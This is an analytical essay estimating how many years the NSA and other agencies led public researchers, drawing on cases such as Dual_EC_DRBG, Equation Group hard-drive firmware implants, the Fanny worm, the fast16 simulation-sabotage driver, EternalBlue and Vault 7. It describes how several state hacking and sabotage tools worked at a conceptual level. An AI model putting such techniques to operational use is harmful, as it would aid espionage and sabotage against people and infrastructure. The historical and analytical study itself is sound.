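Blaze considers the early trouble with SHA a blunder and a sign that the NSA's tools might not be much better than everyone else's. An NSA employee's report on Eurocrypt 1992, an academic conference, discusses MD5, a public hash function from the same family as SHA. The agency later declassified the report. In a comment on Aaronson's *What does the NSA think of academic cryptographers?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak inferred from the MD5 passage that the agency did not foresee the attacks that outsiders published a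 few years later. One employee's report can't establish what the whole agency knew, but it is consistent with the error in SHA.

The Clipper chip, announced in 1993, is more mixed evidence of a government lead. It encrypted telephone calls while the government kept copies of the keys. Each chip had to transmit a block of data that let investigators identify the right key, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to stop users from sending a false block. In 1994 Blaze showed that a user could get past the checksum by trial and error, and so use the strong encryption without letting investigators identify the key.

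The cipher inside the chip, Skipjack, held up better. After the NSA declassified it in 1998, academics found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds, but none on the full cipher that was faster than trying every key. Blaze took this narrow but apparently solid margin of security as evidence of remarkably sophisticated design methods, like those behind DES. The NSA was therefore expert at designing ciphers, but it made an elementary mistake in the rules for using this one.

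Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator used to make cryptographic keys, raised suspicions of a deliberate weakness. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved it in 2006 with the NSA's support. The generator depends on two fixed values, and whoever chose them could have kept secret a relation between them that makes later output predictable. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a conference in August 2007, little more than a year after the standard appeared, but could not show that anyone knew such a relation. In 2013 newspapers used documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden to link the weakness to the NSA, and NIST withdrew the generator the following year.

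If the NSA did plant a backdoor, outsiders soon worked out how it could operate, but they could not use it because they lacked a secret number that the agency would have had. That advantage would not be evidence either way about whether the agency's mathematicians were ahead.

### "A small handful of years"

Brian Snow, a retired NSA cryptographer, gave the most direct public estimate of the codebreaking lead at the RSA Conference in San Francisco in March 2010. Snow had been technical director of the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, which protects American systems. He was on a panel with Diffie, Hellman, Rivest and Shamir when the moderator, Ari Juels, asked what advantages the agency had over the private sector.

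Snow emphasised that he was speaking for himself. According to Waters (2010), in *Cryptographers Warn About Security Dangers in the Cloud at RSA*, he said the NSA was still ahead by "a small handful of years, on average". He credited its budget, a department of PhDs who did nothing but cryptography, and another advantage: "We read what you publish, but we do not publish what we study." Greene (2010), in *Former NSA tech chief*, reports that Snow described a huge gap in the 1980s and acknowledged that the agency had been losing ground for twenty years. Snow said the field was now mature and moved slowly, and the two sides were very close.

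Shamir objected that he had looked through the titles of declassified articles, dating up to 1983, from the NSA's technical journals and found none about public-key encryption. He asked whether that didn't show that the agency had been far behind. Snow answered that "people who invent things in parallel don't always use the same terminology."

Snow had a point, since GCHQ called the idea "non-secret encryption" and Arenth's memorandum used the same term. But at least one NSA article used the public name. Kibler's 1979 warning appeared in "Public-Key Cryptosystems", so Shamir either missed that article or had an incomplete list. The article doesn't show that the NSA was ahead, because Kibler wrote it three years after Diffie and Hellman published. The NSA knew of Williamson's secret work by October 1976, but it remains unknown whether the agency had invented anything similar itself.

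Snow's estimate is valuable because he had seen secret work that outsiders had not. But it is an unsupported judgement about his own former agency, and he may have known less about breaking codes because his job had been to protect them. The agency could also be ahead "on average" even if academics were equally inventive, because it can learn their discoveries on the day of publication, while its own secret discoveries can keep it ahead for years.

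### Flame and the forged certificate

In May 2012 security companies exposed Flame, a spying program that news reports attributed to the United States and Israel. Flame could spread disguised as a genuine Windows update because its makers had used an MD5 collision to forge a certificate, a digital document used to verify where software comes from.

Outsiders already knew in general how to forge a certificate using MD5 collisions. Chinese researchers had announced MD5 collisions in 2004, and by the end of 2008 an international team had forged a certificate using a more flexible type of collision. The forged certificate in the Flame malware dates from February 2010. But when the Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens examined it in 2012, he found that its makers had used an unpublished variant of the attack.

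Flame's makers were therefore at least two years ahead in that variant, which was not public until Stevens reconstructed it from their work. The ability that mattered was forging a certificate through MD5, and they may have had it before the public did. But the earliest firm evidence that they had it dates from more than a year after the public demonstration.

The forgery worked because a Microsoft licensing service was still signing certificates with MD5, years after researchers had shown that this was unsafe. The Conservative had described this gap between publication and practice in 1989. An agency can exploit a published mathematical result if its targets have not yet acted on it.

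### Why the lead narrowed, and where it may last

The main cause was the growth of an open research community. Hellman (2002) recalled in *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* that when he took up cryptography about thirty years earlier, most of his colleagues called him crazy. They told him that the NSA had spent enormous sums on the subject for decades and would classify anything good he found. By the 1990s, researchers held regular international conferences, and companies needed encryption for their products. Researchers also had a serious cipher to attack in DES and a new field to study in public-key encryption. Later NSA designs faced many more capable critics than DES had in 1977.

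A larger academic community does not always shorten an intelligence agency's lead, because the academics may work on other problems. An NSA employee at Eurocrypt 1992 was pleased to find that academics had gone in directions "remarkably far from our own lines of interest", and noted that nobody had presented a new attack on an old design. Aaronson cautions that this was one opinionated person's grumbling. Still, it suggests that fewer academic cryptographers were competing with the NSA in the early 1990s than their total number would imply.

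Leads in recent decades may also have been longer than the known cases suggest, because the longest ones may not have come to light yet. A lead can be measured only after outsiders have found the method and evidence has emerged that an agency had it earlier. For GCHQ's work, that evidence emerged twenty years after outsiders found the method. Snow's testimony is less affected by this problem, since he would have known of at least some unpublished methods, but it covers only the years before he retired.

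People have suspected a hidden lead in elliptic curves, which underlie much modern public-key encryption. Leichter (2008), in *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, described a specialist in algebraic geometry, the field that studies such curves, who left academia for the NSA around 1975. Outsiders first proposed using the curves for encryption a decade later. The story is second-hand, though, and contains no hint of what the man worked on.

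In *The NSA's Cryptographic Capabilities* (2013), Schneier thought it reasonable to assume that the agency knew elliptic-curve techniques that academics did not. He took its promotion of elliptic curves as some indication that it could break them more easily. That is weak evidence, because the NSA had also approved elliptic-curve encryption for classified American data. Schneier proposed using longer keys, which would protect against anything short of a complete break.

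A lead is more likely to last where civilians have little interest or no legal access. Blaze suspected that the NSA was well ahead in tasks such as demodulation (recovering the content of an unfamiliar radio signal) because few civilians study them. On the 2010 panel, Diffie pointed to the many problems that arise only in real signals intelligence work, which the law forbids outsiders to do. Greene also reports him saying that private work on nuclear command and control would be classified immediately, so the researchers could not discuss it or take credit.

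Public research on stray signals faced several of these obstacles at once. Van Eck wrote that foreigners did not know the American test standard, and that the public could not get approved equipment without the US government's permission. Few civilians had a reason to study the problem until he showed how cheap the attack was.

The security engineer Nate Lawson (2010), in *Does anyone have video of this?*, judged the NSA only slightly ahead in narrow areas of cryptography, especially in checking new designs. He expected it to be far ahead in reading stray signals, bugging, covert software and persuading manufacturers to weaken their products. He argued that if a decent cipher with a long key protected the data, the agency would get it some other way.

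## Dating spying and sabotage tools found long after use

Security companies have found several state hacking tools long after their makers first used them, which gives outsiders a way to check Lawson's guess about covert software. Reports of these finds usually stress how long the tools stayed hidden, which was six to twenty-one years in the best-documented cases. The part of the technical lead that anyone can document is shorter, at about five years or less.

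### The Equation Group

*Equation Group* (2015), a report by the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes an espionage group that had been active since at least 2001. Kaspersky named the group for its fondness for encryption and considered it the most advanced it had seen. Its analysts counted more than 500 victims in over 30 countries, including governments, telecommunications companies and nuclear researchers. Because the implants could delete themselves, the analysts assumed the total over the years was in the tens of thousands.

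The analysts made the discovery partly by luck, while studying a different spying tool on a computer in the Middle East that at least five groups had infected. One module on the computer belonged to none of those groups.

The group's start date comes mainly from internet records. Kaspersky found that one of the servers controlling the implants was registered in August 2001, and the earliest samples carry compile dates of 2002. Some other servers appeared to date from 1996, so the group may have started five years earlier. Counting from 2001, it was exposed about 14 years later.

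A module that rewrote the firmware of hard drives impressed the analysts most. A hard drive contains a small computer, and firmware is the program that runs on it. When Windows requests a file, the firmware reads the data from the disk and returns it. Part of the firmware is stored on a chip and part in a reserved area of the disk that the user cannot reach, as Zaddach, Kurmus and colleagues (2013) found on the drive they took apart for *Implementation and Implications of a Stealth Hard-Drive Backdoor*.

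Formatting a disk or reinstalling Windows affects only the space that the firmware makes available to the computer. Altered firmware survives both and can supply a malicious start-up program the next time the machine is switched on. The owner can't easily check for it because, according to Costin Raiu of Kaspersky, drives have a standard command for writing firmware but none for reading it back.

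Kaspersky recovered two versions of the module, with compile dates of 2010 and 2013. The first could reprogram six categories of drive and the second twelve. The analysts found it on only a few victims' machines, and judged the technique to be beyond the abilities of nearly every other advanced group.

### Grounds for linking the group to the NSA

Kaspersky did not name the NSA. Woodward (2015) complained in *Malware infecting hard disk firmware remained hidden for 15 years* that news reports blamed the agency anyway, as they tended to whenever researchers discovered new spying software. In this case, though, there was good evidence for blaming the NSA.

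The best evidence is a leaked NSA catalogue of implants, which the German magazine Der Spiegel published on 29 December 2013. Sean (2015), in *The Equation Group Equals NSA / IRATEMONK*, a post for the security company F-Secure, matched the module Kaspersky reported to a catalogue entry called IRATEMONK. The entry describes an implant in hard-drive firmware that takes control when the computer starts. It covers drives from Western Digital, Seagate, Maxtor and Samsung, the same four makes as the module compiled in 2010.

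Codenames also match. Kaspersky found a keystroke-recording plugin called GROK, and documents in Der Spiegel had mentioned a keystroke recorder with the same name. Kaspersky had collected one of the group's tools by December 2008, five years before the catalogue appeared, which counts against the possibility that someone copied codenames from the leaked documents to frame the agency.

Schneier (2015), in *The Equation Group's Sophisticated Hacking and Exploitation Tools*, cites a Reuters report in which a former NSA employee confirmed Kaspersky's analysis. A second former intelligence operative told Reuters that the NSA had developed a way to hide spyware in hard drives, but did not know which operations had used it. Schneier concludes that the Equation Group is "almost certainly the NSA". That seems right, although the NSA has not confirmed it and both of Reuters' sources were anonymous.

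### How far ahead the firmware technique was

The group's age does not show when the firmware technique was developed, which may have been much later than 2001. Three pieces of evidence are relevant to when the NSA had it.

| Evidence | Date | What it establishes | Years before the public demonstrations of 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of projects for NSA interns | 2006 | The idea | About 7 |
| IRATEMONK catalogue entry | 2008 | A tool in use | About 5 |
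| Oldest recovered module | June 2010 | A working tool | About 3 |

The earliest date, 2006, is the least certain. A reader's comment under Kaspersky's announcement gives it as the year of the intern project, which the comment quotes from another leaked document. The project was to alter a drive's firmware so that the drive concealed half of its space. This would hide data but would not by itself make an implant persist.

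The catalogue entry, which *IRATEMONK* (Schneier, 2014) reproduces and dates to 2008, is better evidence. It lists the tool's status as "Released / Deployed", so the agency had a finished tool by then.

The recovered module fits that date. trulycrisp, in *Drive Firmware Security*, analysed the 2010 version and found it so mature that its makers had probably been developing it for several years. trulycrisp also found that a driver packed inside the module has a false date stamp of August 2001, because its makers built it with a Microsoft compiler released in February 2002. Relying on that stamp would have made the module seem nine years older.

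Public researchers developed the technique twice in 2013. Jeroen Domburg, a hardware hobbyist, reverse-engineered a hard drive and showed at the hacker camp OHM 2013 that he could put a backdoor in its firmware. Zaddach and colleagues independently put a backdoor in the firmware of another manufacturer's drive, using only public information and their own reverse engineering. Both results came before Der Spiegel published the catalogue, so the researchers did not have it as a guide.

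The academic project took about ten person-months, less than one per cent of the labour RAND allots to a standard operation by a leading state group. The altered drive wrote data less than one per cent more slowly than a normal one, and the team argued that "moderately funded criminals" could build such a drive.

The researchers' backdoor was still a prototype. It could change data being written to the disk, but it became unstable when it tried to read several blocks in a row, so they completed their demonstration on a simulated drive. The NSA's tool already worked on four makes of drive in 2008.

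The technical lead in a working firmware implant should therefore be recorded as "≥ 5" years, because the tool was in use by 2008 and the demonstrations came in 2013. The agency's lead in the general idea was probably smaller than the intern project suggests. Zaddach and colleagues cite a public talk from 2006 on hiding malicious code in a computer's start-up firmware, and one from 2007 on hiding it in expansion cards. Applying the same idea to a hard drive took a lot of work but not much imagination.

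Some of the NSA's advantage may also have come from drive makers' internal documents. The 2010 module uses many commands that the makers had not published, and trulycrisp doubts that anyone could have worked them all out by reverse engineering. Several appear in an internal Western Digital manual from 2006. It is unknown whether the companies helped, and EFF, a civil-liberties group, thought the evidence too thin to support a conclusion either way. If the agency had the manuals, equally skilled outsiders without them would have needed longer to cover as many drives.

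The firmware implant also stayed hidden for much less than 14 years. The NSA was using it by 2008 and the catalogue exposed it in December 2013, so it stayed hidden for at least five years. According to the headline of Woodward's article, firmware malware stayed hidden for 15 years. That roughly matches the group's age counted from 2001, but nobody has traced the firmware technique back that far.

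### Fanny: two short-lived flaws in a long-lived worm

The group's software flaws stayed secret for less time than the group was active. Fanny was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, in this case on USB sticks. According to Kaspersky's *A Fanny Equation*, its compile stamp is 28 July 2008. The company's systems detected a copy that December, so the worm was compiled at most a few months after the stamped date, and it cannot have been compiled long before it.

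Fanny seems to have been designed mainly to map networks with no internet connection. It reserved about a megabyte of hidden space on each USB stick, where it stored details of the computers it reached. When the stick was next plugged into an infected machine that was online, the worm sent those details to its operators. The operators could also use the stick to send commands back to the offline computers.

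The worm relied on two zero-days. The first, in the way Windows displays shortcut icons, let it run as soon as someone opened the USB stick's folder. The second gave it full control of the machine. Both later turned up in Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz and became public in 2010.

Microsoft repaired the second flaw in 2009, no more than 17 months after Fanny's compile date. The shortcut flaw stayed secret for 23 months after that date. UT Austin's lecture slides, *Stuxnet*, date the flaw's first public record to 30 June 2010, and Microsoft issued a patch that August. The group may have found either flaw before it compiled this copy of Fanny, so both may have been secret for longer. The group's technical lead on the shortcut flaw was also at least 23 months, because outsiders learned of the flaw only by catching Stuxnet.

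The August patch was incomplete. *The ghost of Stuxnet past* (Grooten, 2015) reports that researchers at HP's Zero Day Initiative found a way around it, which Microsoft closed in March 2015. Brian Gorenc of HP found it hard to believe that nobody had noticed the gap earlier. An agency may have noticed it and had a related zero-day for up to four and a half years, but this is speculation.

Fanny stayed unrecognised until February 2015, an exposure delay of about six and a half years. Kaspersky had a copy for nearly all of that time. Its products blocked the worm in 2008 but classified it as a variant of Zlob, a common family of criminal malware. The worm's developers had encouraged this mistake by including code that imitated an ordinary criminal program, apparently so that automatic scanners would delete the worm before anyone studied it.

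In 2010, researchers noticed that an older "Zlob" sample had used Stuxnet's shortcut exploit, but hardly anyone followed it up. Four years later, Kaspersky wrote a detection rule for the Equation Group's library of exploits, and the rule detected the Fanny worm. By then, both flaws that Fanny exploited had been public or repaired for years. The worm had survived because of its disguise and because some machines remained unpatched. Over five months, these machines still contacted its old control server from more than 11,000 internet addresses.

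Kaspersky also concluded that the Equation Group had these exploits "years before the Stuxnet group", but its own dates show shorter gaps. Stuxnet's makers added one exploit in June 2009 and the other in March 2010, eleven and twenty months after Fanny's compile date. These gaps may not measure a lead, because Kaspersky's main report considers the two groups either identical or close partners. If so, one team was reusing its own exploits or passing them to a partner.

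### fast16: corrupted calculations from 2005

A sabotage tool took the longest to be exposed. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, published *fast16* in April 2026 and updated it in May. The paper describes a Windows driver, a program that runs with the operating system's own privileges. Its makers built the driver on 19 July 2005, nearly 21 years before the paper appeared and five years before Stuxnet became public.

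The driver sat between the disk and the rest of Windows. Whenever Windows loaded a program built with Intel's compiler, the driver checked the program's code against 101 rules, each pairing a pattern to look for with a change to make. The changes affected only the copy in memory, so the file on the disk still looked normal. Most of the rules redirected the program's flow. One inserted a block of arithmetic that altered the program's numerical results.

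Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* reconstructs that arithmetic. The inserted code let a simulation run normally until it reached a certain stage, then recorded the highest value so far and set two thresholds around it. It left values below the lower threshold alone and replaced those above the upper threshold with a fixed number. Between the thresholds, it moved steadily from the unaltered values to that number. From then on, part of the output followed the saboteurs' curve instead of the physics.

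An engineer might have caught the error by repeating the calculation on another computer. The tool's makers seem to have planned for this, because a companion program copied the driver across the local network. It got into other machines through weak or default administrator passwords, so it needed no zero-day, and it installed itself with Windows' own management functions. It also checked for specific security products and stopped if it found one.

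The name fast16 became public in April 2017, nine years before the report, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA files. The files included a list of driver names that helped the agency's operators recognise other hackers' implants on a target machine. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". Someone had also uploaded the companion program to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, almost a decade before the report, but only one of the service's scanners ever flagged it. SentinelLABS found the program while searching old collections for early malware that used the scripting language Lua.

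This copy's exposure delay was at most 20 years and 9 months, from July 2005 to April 2026. The exact delay is unknown because SentinelLABS names no victim and the date of first use is unknown. The driver's useful life was much shorter, because it can't run on Windows 7, released in 2009, or anything later.

### What remains inference about fast16

SentinelLABS matched fast16's rules to three engineering packages but could not identify all the targets. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed two targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. It concluded that the tool tampered with simulations of high-explosive detonations.

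*Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports Symantec's finding that the malware acted only when the simulated material passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and reaches 30 only under shock compression like that in an implosion bomb. The threshold is strong evidence of the malware's purpose because it comes from the code itself.

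The code does not show whose simulations the malware targeted, but Iran is the leading candidate. SentinelLABS points to public reporting that connects LS-DYNA with Iran's suspected weapons research, and the dates are consistent with an Iranian target. *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear programme* (Fountain, 2026) still describes that target only as likely. No one has shown that the sabotage worked. Reversemode thinks it probably did, but cites no failed test or delayed project.

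American authorship is also an inference. The leaked list shows that the NSA knew of the driver and wanted its operators to leave it alone, which would make sense if the tool belonged to the agency or an ally. Reversemode considers it plausible that the United States, Israel or both had a good view into Iranian scientific networks. SentinelLABS found version-control marks in the code of a kind Unix programmers used in the 1970s and 1980s. It took them as a sign of veteran engineers in a long-running, well-funded programme, which points to a state but doesn't identify it.

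The technical lead is unknown. Many of the parts were familiar in 2005, when worms were common and antivirus programs already scanned files for patterns in a similar way. The choice of target and the mathematics were unusual, and the mathematics required detailed knowledge of how the victims' simulations worked. If no outsider had described such an attack before 2026, the idea would have been at least 20 years ahead of public knowledge, but none of the analyses addresses whether anyone had.

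### Rebuilding the NSA's catalogue

The leaked catalogue allowed a more direct test of how hard the NSA's tools were to match. Michael Ossmann, a radio engineer and security researcher, read it and set out with other hackers to build versions of the tools from cheap parts and open designs. They called the project the NSA Playset.

Ossmann began with the radio retroreflectors, which looked like the most exotic items. These tiny bugs have no power supply. An operator aims a radio beam at one from a distance, and the reflection carries whatever signal the bug is attached to, such as keystrokes or the picture on a screen. *The NSA Playset* (2014), DEF CON's announcement of his 8 August talk, says that nobody had demonstrated the technology in public before and that anyone with "modest soldering skills" could build a retroreflector. He had working units just over seven months after the catalogue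 appeared.

Techdirt's *Wish You Had NSA's Cool Spying Toys?* (2014) reported that people could often build the project's tools in a few hours. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Show NSA's Capabilities Are Not Magic* put the number of active contributors at 10 to 20. Gallagher (2015) counted more than a dozen devices by August 2015 and noted that security researchers had developed many of the catalogue's software components before the leak.

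The NSA's technical lead in retroreflectors should be recorded as "≥ 5" years, from the 2008 catalogue to its publication in December 2013, because the leak came before any public demonstration. The seven months Ossmann took to reproduce the devices after the leak do not measure that lead. He knew from the catalogue that they worked and roughly what they did, which is often the hardest part of an invention. He also had radio equipment that hobbyists could not have bought cheaply in 2008.

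The speed of the rebuilding suggests that outsiders could probably have built retroreflectors for computers years earlier. The principle was already old. Motherboard's *Let's Play NSA! The Hackers Open-Sourcing Top Secret Spy Tools* traces it to "The Thing", a Soviet bug that hung in the American ambassador's residence in Moscow in the 1940s. The lead seems to have lasted because few outsiders had a reason to try, as with stray signals before van Eck.

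The Playset was an easier test than it might seem, because its members chose what to build. When Ossmann and Pierce wrote in *The NSA Playset* that open-source parts could reproduce nearly all of the hardware capabilities, they were advertising a talk. It is also much easier to build a device that works on a conference table than one that must work unattended for years inside a foreign ministry.

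### Better technique, or better concealment?

One explanation for these cases is that the agencies had better technique. The firmware implant supports this, since the NSA had a reliable tool for several makes of drive at least five years before outsiders had an unstable one for a single model. Kaspersky also thought that GrayFish, the Equation Group's most advanced implant, took over a computer's start-up in a more complex way than any other implant it had seen. Designing fast16 required programming skill and expert knowledge of physics.

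The agencies may mostly have combined known techniques with money, patience and secrecy. Much of what the Equation Group did required no secret knowledge. Its GrayFish malware got past a Windows security check by using a flaw, public since 2009, in a CD-copying program. The group also captured an exploit from the hackers behind the 2009 Aurora attacks on Google and other companies, and used it against government users in Afghanistan.

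Some operations depended on physical access as well as code. After a scientific conference in Houston, several participants received a disc of the proceedings in the post, and it infected their computers. Kaspersky did not believe the organisers were responsible and suspected that someone had intercepted the discs and replaced them, which few criminals could arrange, however skilled they were at writing malware.

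The group also chose its victims carefully, which left security companies fewer infected machines on which to find a sample. It usually installed a small implant first to check whether the victim was of interest, and removed it if not. One attack through internet forums affected only logged-in members and excluded visitors from certain networks in Jordan, Turkey and Egypt.

The second reading fits most of these tools better. Outsiders who saw them were impressed but seldom baffled. Schneier predicted in 2015 that criminals would have versions of the Equation Group's techniques in three to five years. The security researcher Nicholas Weaver commented on his post that the firmware attack was already "the stuff of Ph.D. theses".

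However, the sample is biased toward that conclusion. Analysts found Fanny by searching for code they had already linked to the group, and fast16 by searching for a scripting language they knew. A tool built on a method that no outsider understood would be much harder to recognise, and might still be filed in a malware collection under the name of a common criminal program.

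## What three leaked arsenals show

Security companies can find only the tools they recognise, but a thief who copies an agency's files takes whatever is in them, so a leak includes ordinary tools as well as the best ones. Unlike a single implant found on a victim's computer, a leak also shows many tools as they stood on one date. Outsiders can then count how many relied on flaws that were already public, and track whether anyone else later found the remaining flaws.

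A leak isn't a random sample of an arsenal. The thief can copy only what is within reach, the publisher may hold some of it back, and the files may be years old when they appear. One of the three arsenals came from the NSA and another from the CIA. The third is Coruna, an iPhone hacking kit whose maker nobody has publicly identified. Researchers obtained a complete copy in late 2025, after criminals put it on their websites.

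### The Shadow Brokers and EternalBlue

The Shadow Brokers, whose leak contained the name fast16, first appeared in August 2016 and offered to auction the Equation Group's hacking tools. The samples they gave away attacked network equipment from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet. Reuters (2016) reported that American investigators were pursuing a theory that an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them.

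On 14 April 2017 the group published a much larger set of Windows tools. It included exploits, the DoublePulsar backdoor that some of them installed, and DanderSpritz, a framework for working inside a computer after breaking in. The files were already about four years old. emptywheel's *The EternalBlue Source Might Have Been Able to “Fish DOD with Dynamite”* quotes the group's claim that they came from a 2013 operations disk. *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools* (Schneier, 2017) puts the theft in 2012 or 2013, based on the documents' timestamps and the tools' limited support for Windows 8. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) dates the DanderSpritz files to mid-2013.

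The most famous exploit in the set was EternalBlue. It used a flaw in Windows network file sharing to let an outsider run programs on another computer without the user doing anything. Three former NSA operators told the New York Times, in a report the NZ Herald carried, that analysts had spent almost a year finding the flaw and writing the exploit. Early versions crashed so many targets that staff called it EternalBlueScreen, and a senior supervisor had to approve each target. The agency needed a few years to make it stable.

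Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft* summarises a Washington Post report that the NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years. The flaw was therefore secret for at least five years. The technical lead should also be recorded as "≥ 5", because the NSA ended the secret itself by warning Microsoft before any outsider had published the flaw. Both figures depend on anonymous former employees. The disk provides a firmer but lower minimum, since even if it was written on the last day of 2013, it predates the patch by more than three years.

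The same report says that the NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. In January 2017 the Shadow Brokers advertised some of the Windows tools. In February Microsoft cancelled its monthly release of patches, which it had never done before, and on 14 March it repaired the flaw without crediting anyone for reporting it. Microsoft would not confirm where the warning came from. Nextgov's *Microsoft says it's all patched up* (2017) reports that on the day of the leak the company said only reporters had contacted it about the released material, which does not rule out a warning before the release. The timing makes the Post's account very likely.

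Many organisations did not install the March patch. On 12 May a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread between machines, locking files and demanding payment. It reached at least 150 countries, according to Reuters' *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017), and British hospitals turned patients away. The New York Times attributed WannaCry to North Korea, and a second attack built on EternalBlue, NotPetya, to Russia. NotPetya cost the drug company Merck $670 million. Other groups needed only weeks to use the published exploit, so the NSA's advantage had lain in finding the flaw and making the exploit reliable, which took much more skill than using it.

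### What happened to the other Windows exploits

Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017), published as soon as the company had examined the leak, accounts for twelve exploits.

| What became of the flaw | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Microsoft repaired it between 2008 and 2010 | EclipsedWing, EducatedScholar, EmeraldThread |
| Microsoft repaired it in 2014, after detecting attacks | EskimoRoll |
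| Microsoft repaired it in March 2017, after the NSA's reported warning | EternalBlue, EternalChampion, EternalRomance, EternalSynergy |
| It affected only older products that Microsoft no longer supported by the time of the leak | ErraticGopher, EnglishmanDentist, EsteemAudit, ExplodingCan |

A quarter of the exploits on a working disk from 2013 used flaws that Microsoft had fixed at least two years earlier. The NSA presumably kept them because many of its targets were slow to install patches. The agency's quarterly had described this gap between knowledge and practice in 1989.

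Schneier left out the four exploits for unsupported products and counted five serious zero-days among the other eight. He concluded that outsiders had independently discovered only one of the five, the flaw behind EskimoRoll. That flaw let anyone with an ordinary account on an organisation's network take over an administrator's account. Microsoft's *Additional information about CVE-2014-6324* (2014) reports that someone was already using it in "limited, targeted attacks", but does not identify the attackers. If they were NSA operators, Microsoft fixed the flaw after an NSA operation was exposed, and outsiders may never have discovered it independently.

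The four flaws that went unreported until 2017 are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the exploits shared parts. EternalRomance and EternalSynergy used the same main flaw, and EternalSynergy used another component from EternalChampion. An outsider who found the shared flaw would have undermined two tools at once, so the four exploits are not four independent tests of whether outsiders were likely to find what the NSA had.

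Schneier's count may also understate how many zero-days the NSA held in 2013. Microsoft still supported Windows XP and its server equivalent then, so the four exploits for older products may have been zero-days too. Two researchers at a Chinese university published one of those flaws, the one behind ExplodingCan, in late March 2017, about three weeks before the leak. That would give the NSA a technical lead of at least three years, but the researchers said that attackers had been using the flaw since the previous summer, so the researchers may have learned of it from an attack.

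### What "never rediscovered" leaves out

A reader of Schneier's post objected that outsiders might have discovered the four flaws without announcing them. Two years later, Symantec's *Buckeye* showed that at least one espionage group had been using one of them. Other researchers have linked the group, also called Buckeye, to China's Ministry of State Security. On 31 March 2016 it attacked a target in Hong Kong with a tool that used the flaw behind EternalRomance and EternalSynergy and installed a version of DoublePulsar. This was almost a year before Microsoft fixed the flaw and more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published the exploits.

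Symantec did not know how Buckeye got NSA tools. *UPSynergy* (Lechtik and Grossman, 2019) presents good evidence that the group rebuilt the exploit from recorded network traffic, probably after watching the NSA attack a Chinese machine. Buckeye's tool contained odd fixed values of the kind a developer would copy from a recording. Buckeye had also found an additional zero-day to make the exploit work on newer versions of Windows, which it would hardly have needed if it had the NSA's complete tools.

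This was not an independent rediscovery, so it doesn't show that the NSA had lost its technical lead. But Buckeye developed the extra zero-day itself and was using it by March 2016. Symantec reported it to Microsoft in September 2018, and Microsoft fixed it in March 2019, so it stayed secret for at least two years and eleven months. Lechtik and Grossman infer that Chinese developers had similar expertise in this part of Windows at roughly the same time as the NSA. The Chinese version of the exploit took fewer steps, though it was slightly more likely to crash the target.

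Another Chinese group, APT31, obtained the NSA's actual files. Itkin and Cohen found four exploits in DanderSpritz for gaining full control of a Windows computer after a first break-in, two of them zero-days when the framework was built. APT31 copied one of the zero-days in 2014 and used its version until the American defence company Lockheed Martin caught it and told Microsoft. Microsoft repaired that flaw in March 2017 and the other flaw two months later, apparently because of the Shadow Brokers leak. Itkin and Cohen knew of no earlier public mention of the second flaw.

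These cases weaken the NSA's idea of "nobody but us", which held that only the agency had the skill to exploit certain flaws. They also show that a lead over the public does not necessarily mean a lead over other states. The NSA had the exploit that APT31 copied by 2013, and the Chinese group had its own version in 2014, but the public did not learn of the flaw until 2017.

NSA staff have responded to outside studies of rediscovery by claiming that the agency uses whole classes of flaws that researchers do not know about. Schneier replies in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* that the leaked flaws were not consistently different from those that researchers find. This is persuasive for the exploits on the disk. However, operators risked losing the disk by carrying it into everyday work, so the agency may have kept its rarest methods elsewhere. The disk still held important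 tools. Current and former officials called the Shadow Brokers' disclosures catastrophic for the agency, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*.

### Vault 7: the CIA's workshop

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, the CIA files stolen in April 2016, with a first release of 8,761 documents and files. WikiLeaks' *Vault 7* (2017) claimed that the agency had lost control of most of its hacking arsenal, but the first release was more limited. A press report on MacSurfer found many of the documents incomplete or redacted, and said they seemed to come partly from an internal wiki and partly from users' own folders. The Washington Times (2017) described them as details of some of the roughly 500 projects of one unit, the Engineering Development Group.

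Much of the material was borrowed. The CIA kept a library called UMBRAGE, which collected techniques from malware that other groups and governments had written. The Conversation's *WikiLeaks Vault 7 reveals staggering breadth of CIA hacking* stresses that the agency could use it to make an attack look like someone else's work. According to the library's own description, its purpose was to let developers build small tools quickly from working code. In either case the CIA was drawing on what others had invented. But good engineers reuse routine parts, and we can learn little from a borrowed keystroke recorder about how the CIA's engineers solved the hard problems.

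The agency's implants for Apple computers allow a closer comparison with public work. One, Sonic Screwdriver, hid in a network adapter that plugged into a MacBook's Thunderbolt port, and ran code as the laptop started up. Its manual is dated November 2012. In December 2014, the researcher Trammell Hudson showed a related attack, Thunderstrike, which rewrote the laptop's start-up firmware. The malicious code therefore remained even if the operating system was reinstalled or the hard drive was replaced.

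The CIA's manual predates Thunderstrike by two years, but it came four months after a July 2012 talk at the Black Hat security conference, in which another researcher, known as snare, described attacking a MacBook through a Thunderbolt network adapter. The CIA may have had the tool before it wrote the manual, so its technical lead is unknown. DarkSeaSkies, a firmware implant for the MacBook Air, appears in a requirements document from January 2009, more than three years before snare's talk. The document shows that the agency wanted the tool, but not that it worked, and speakers at Black Hat had already discussed attacks on this kind of firmware in 2007.

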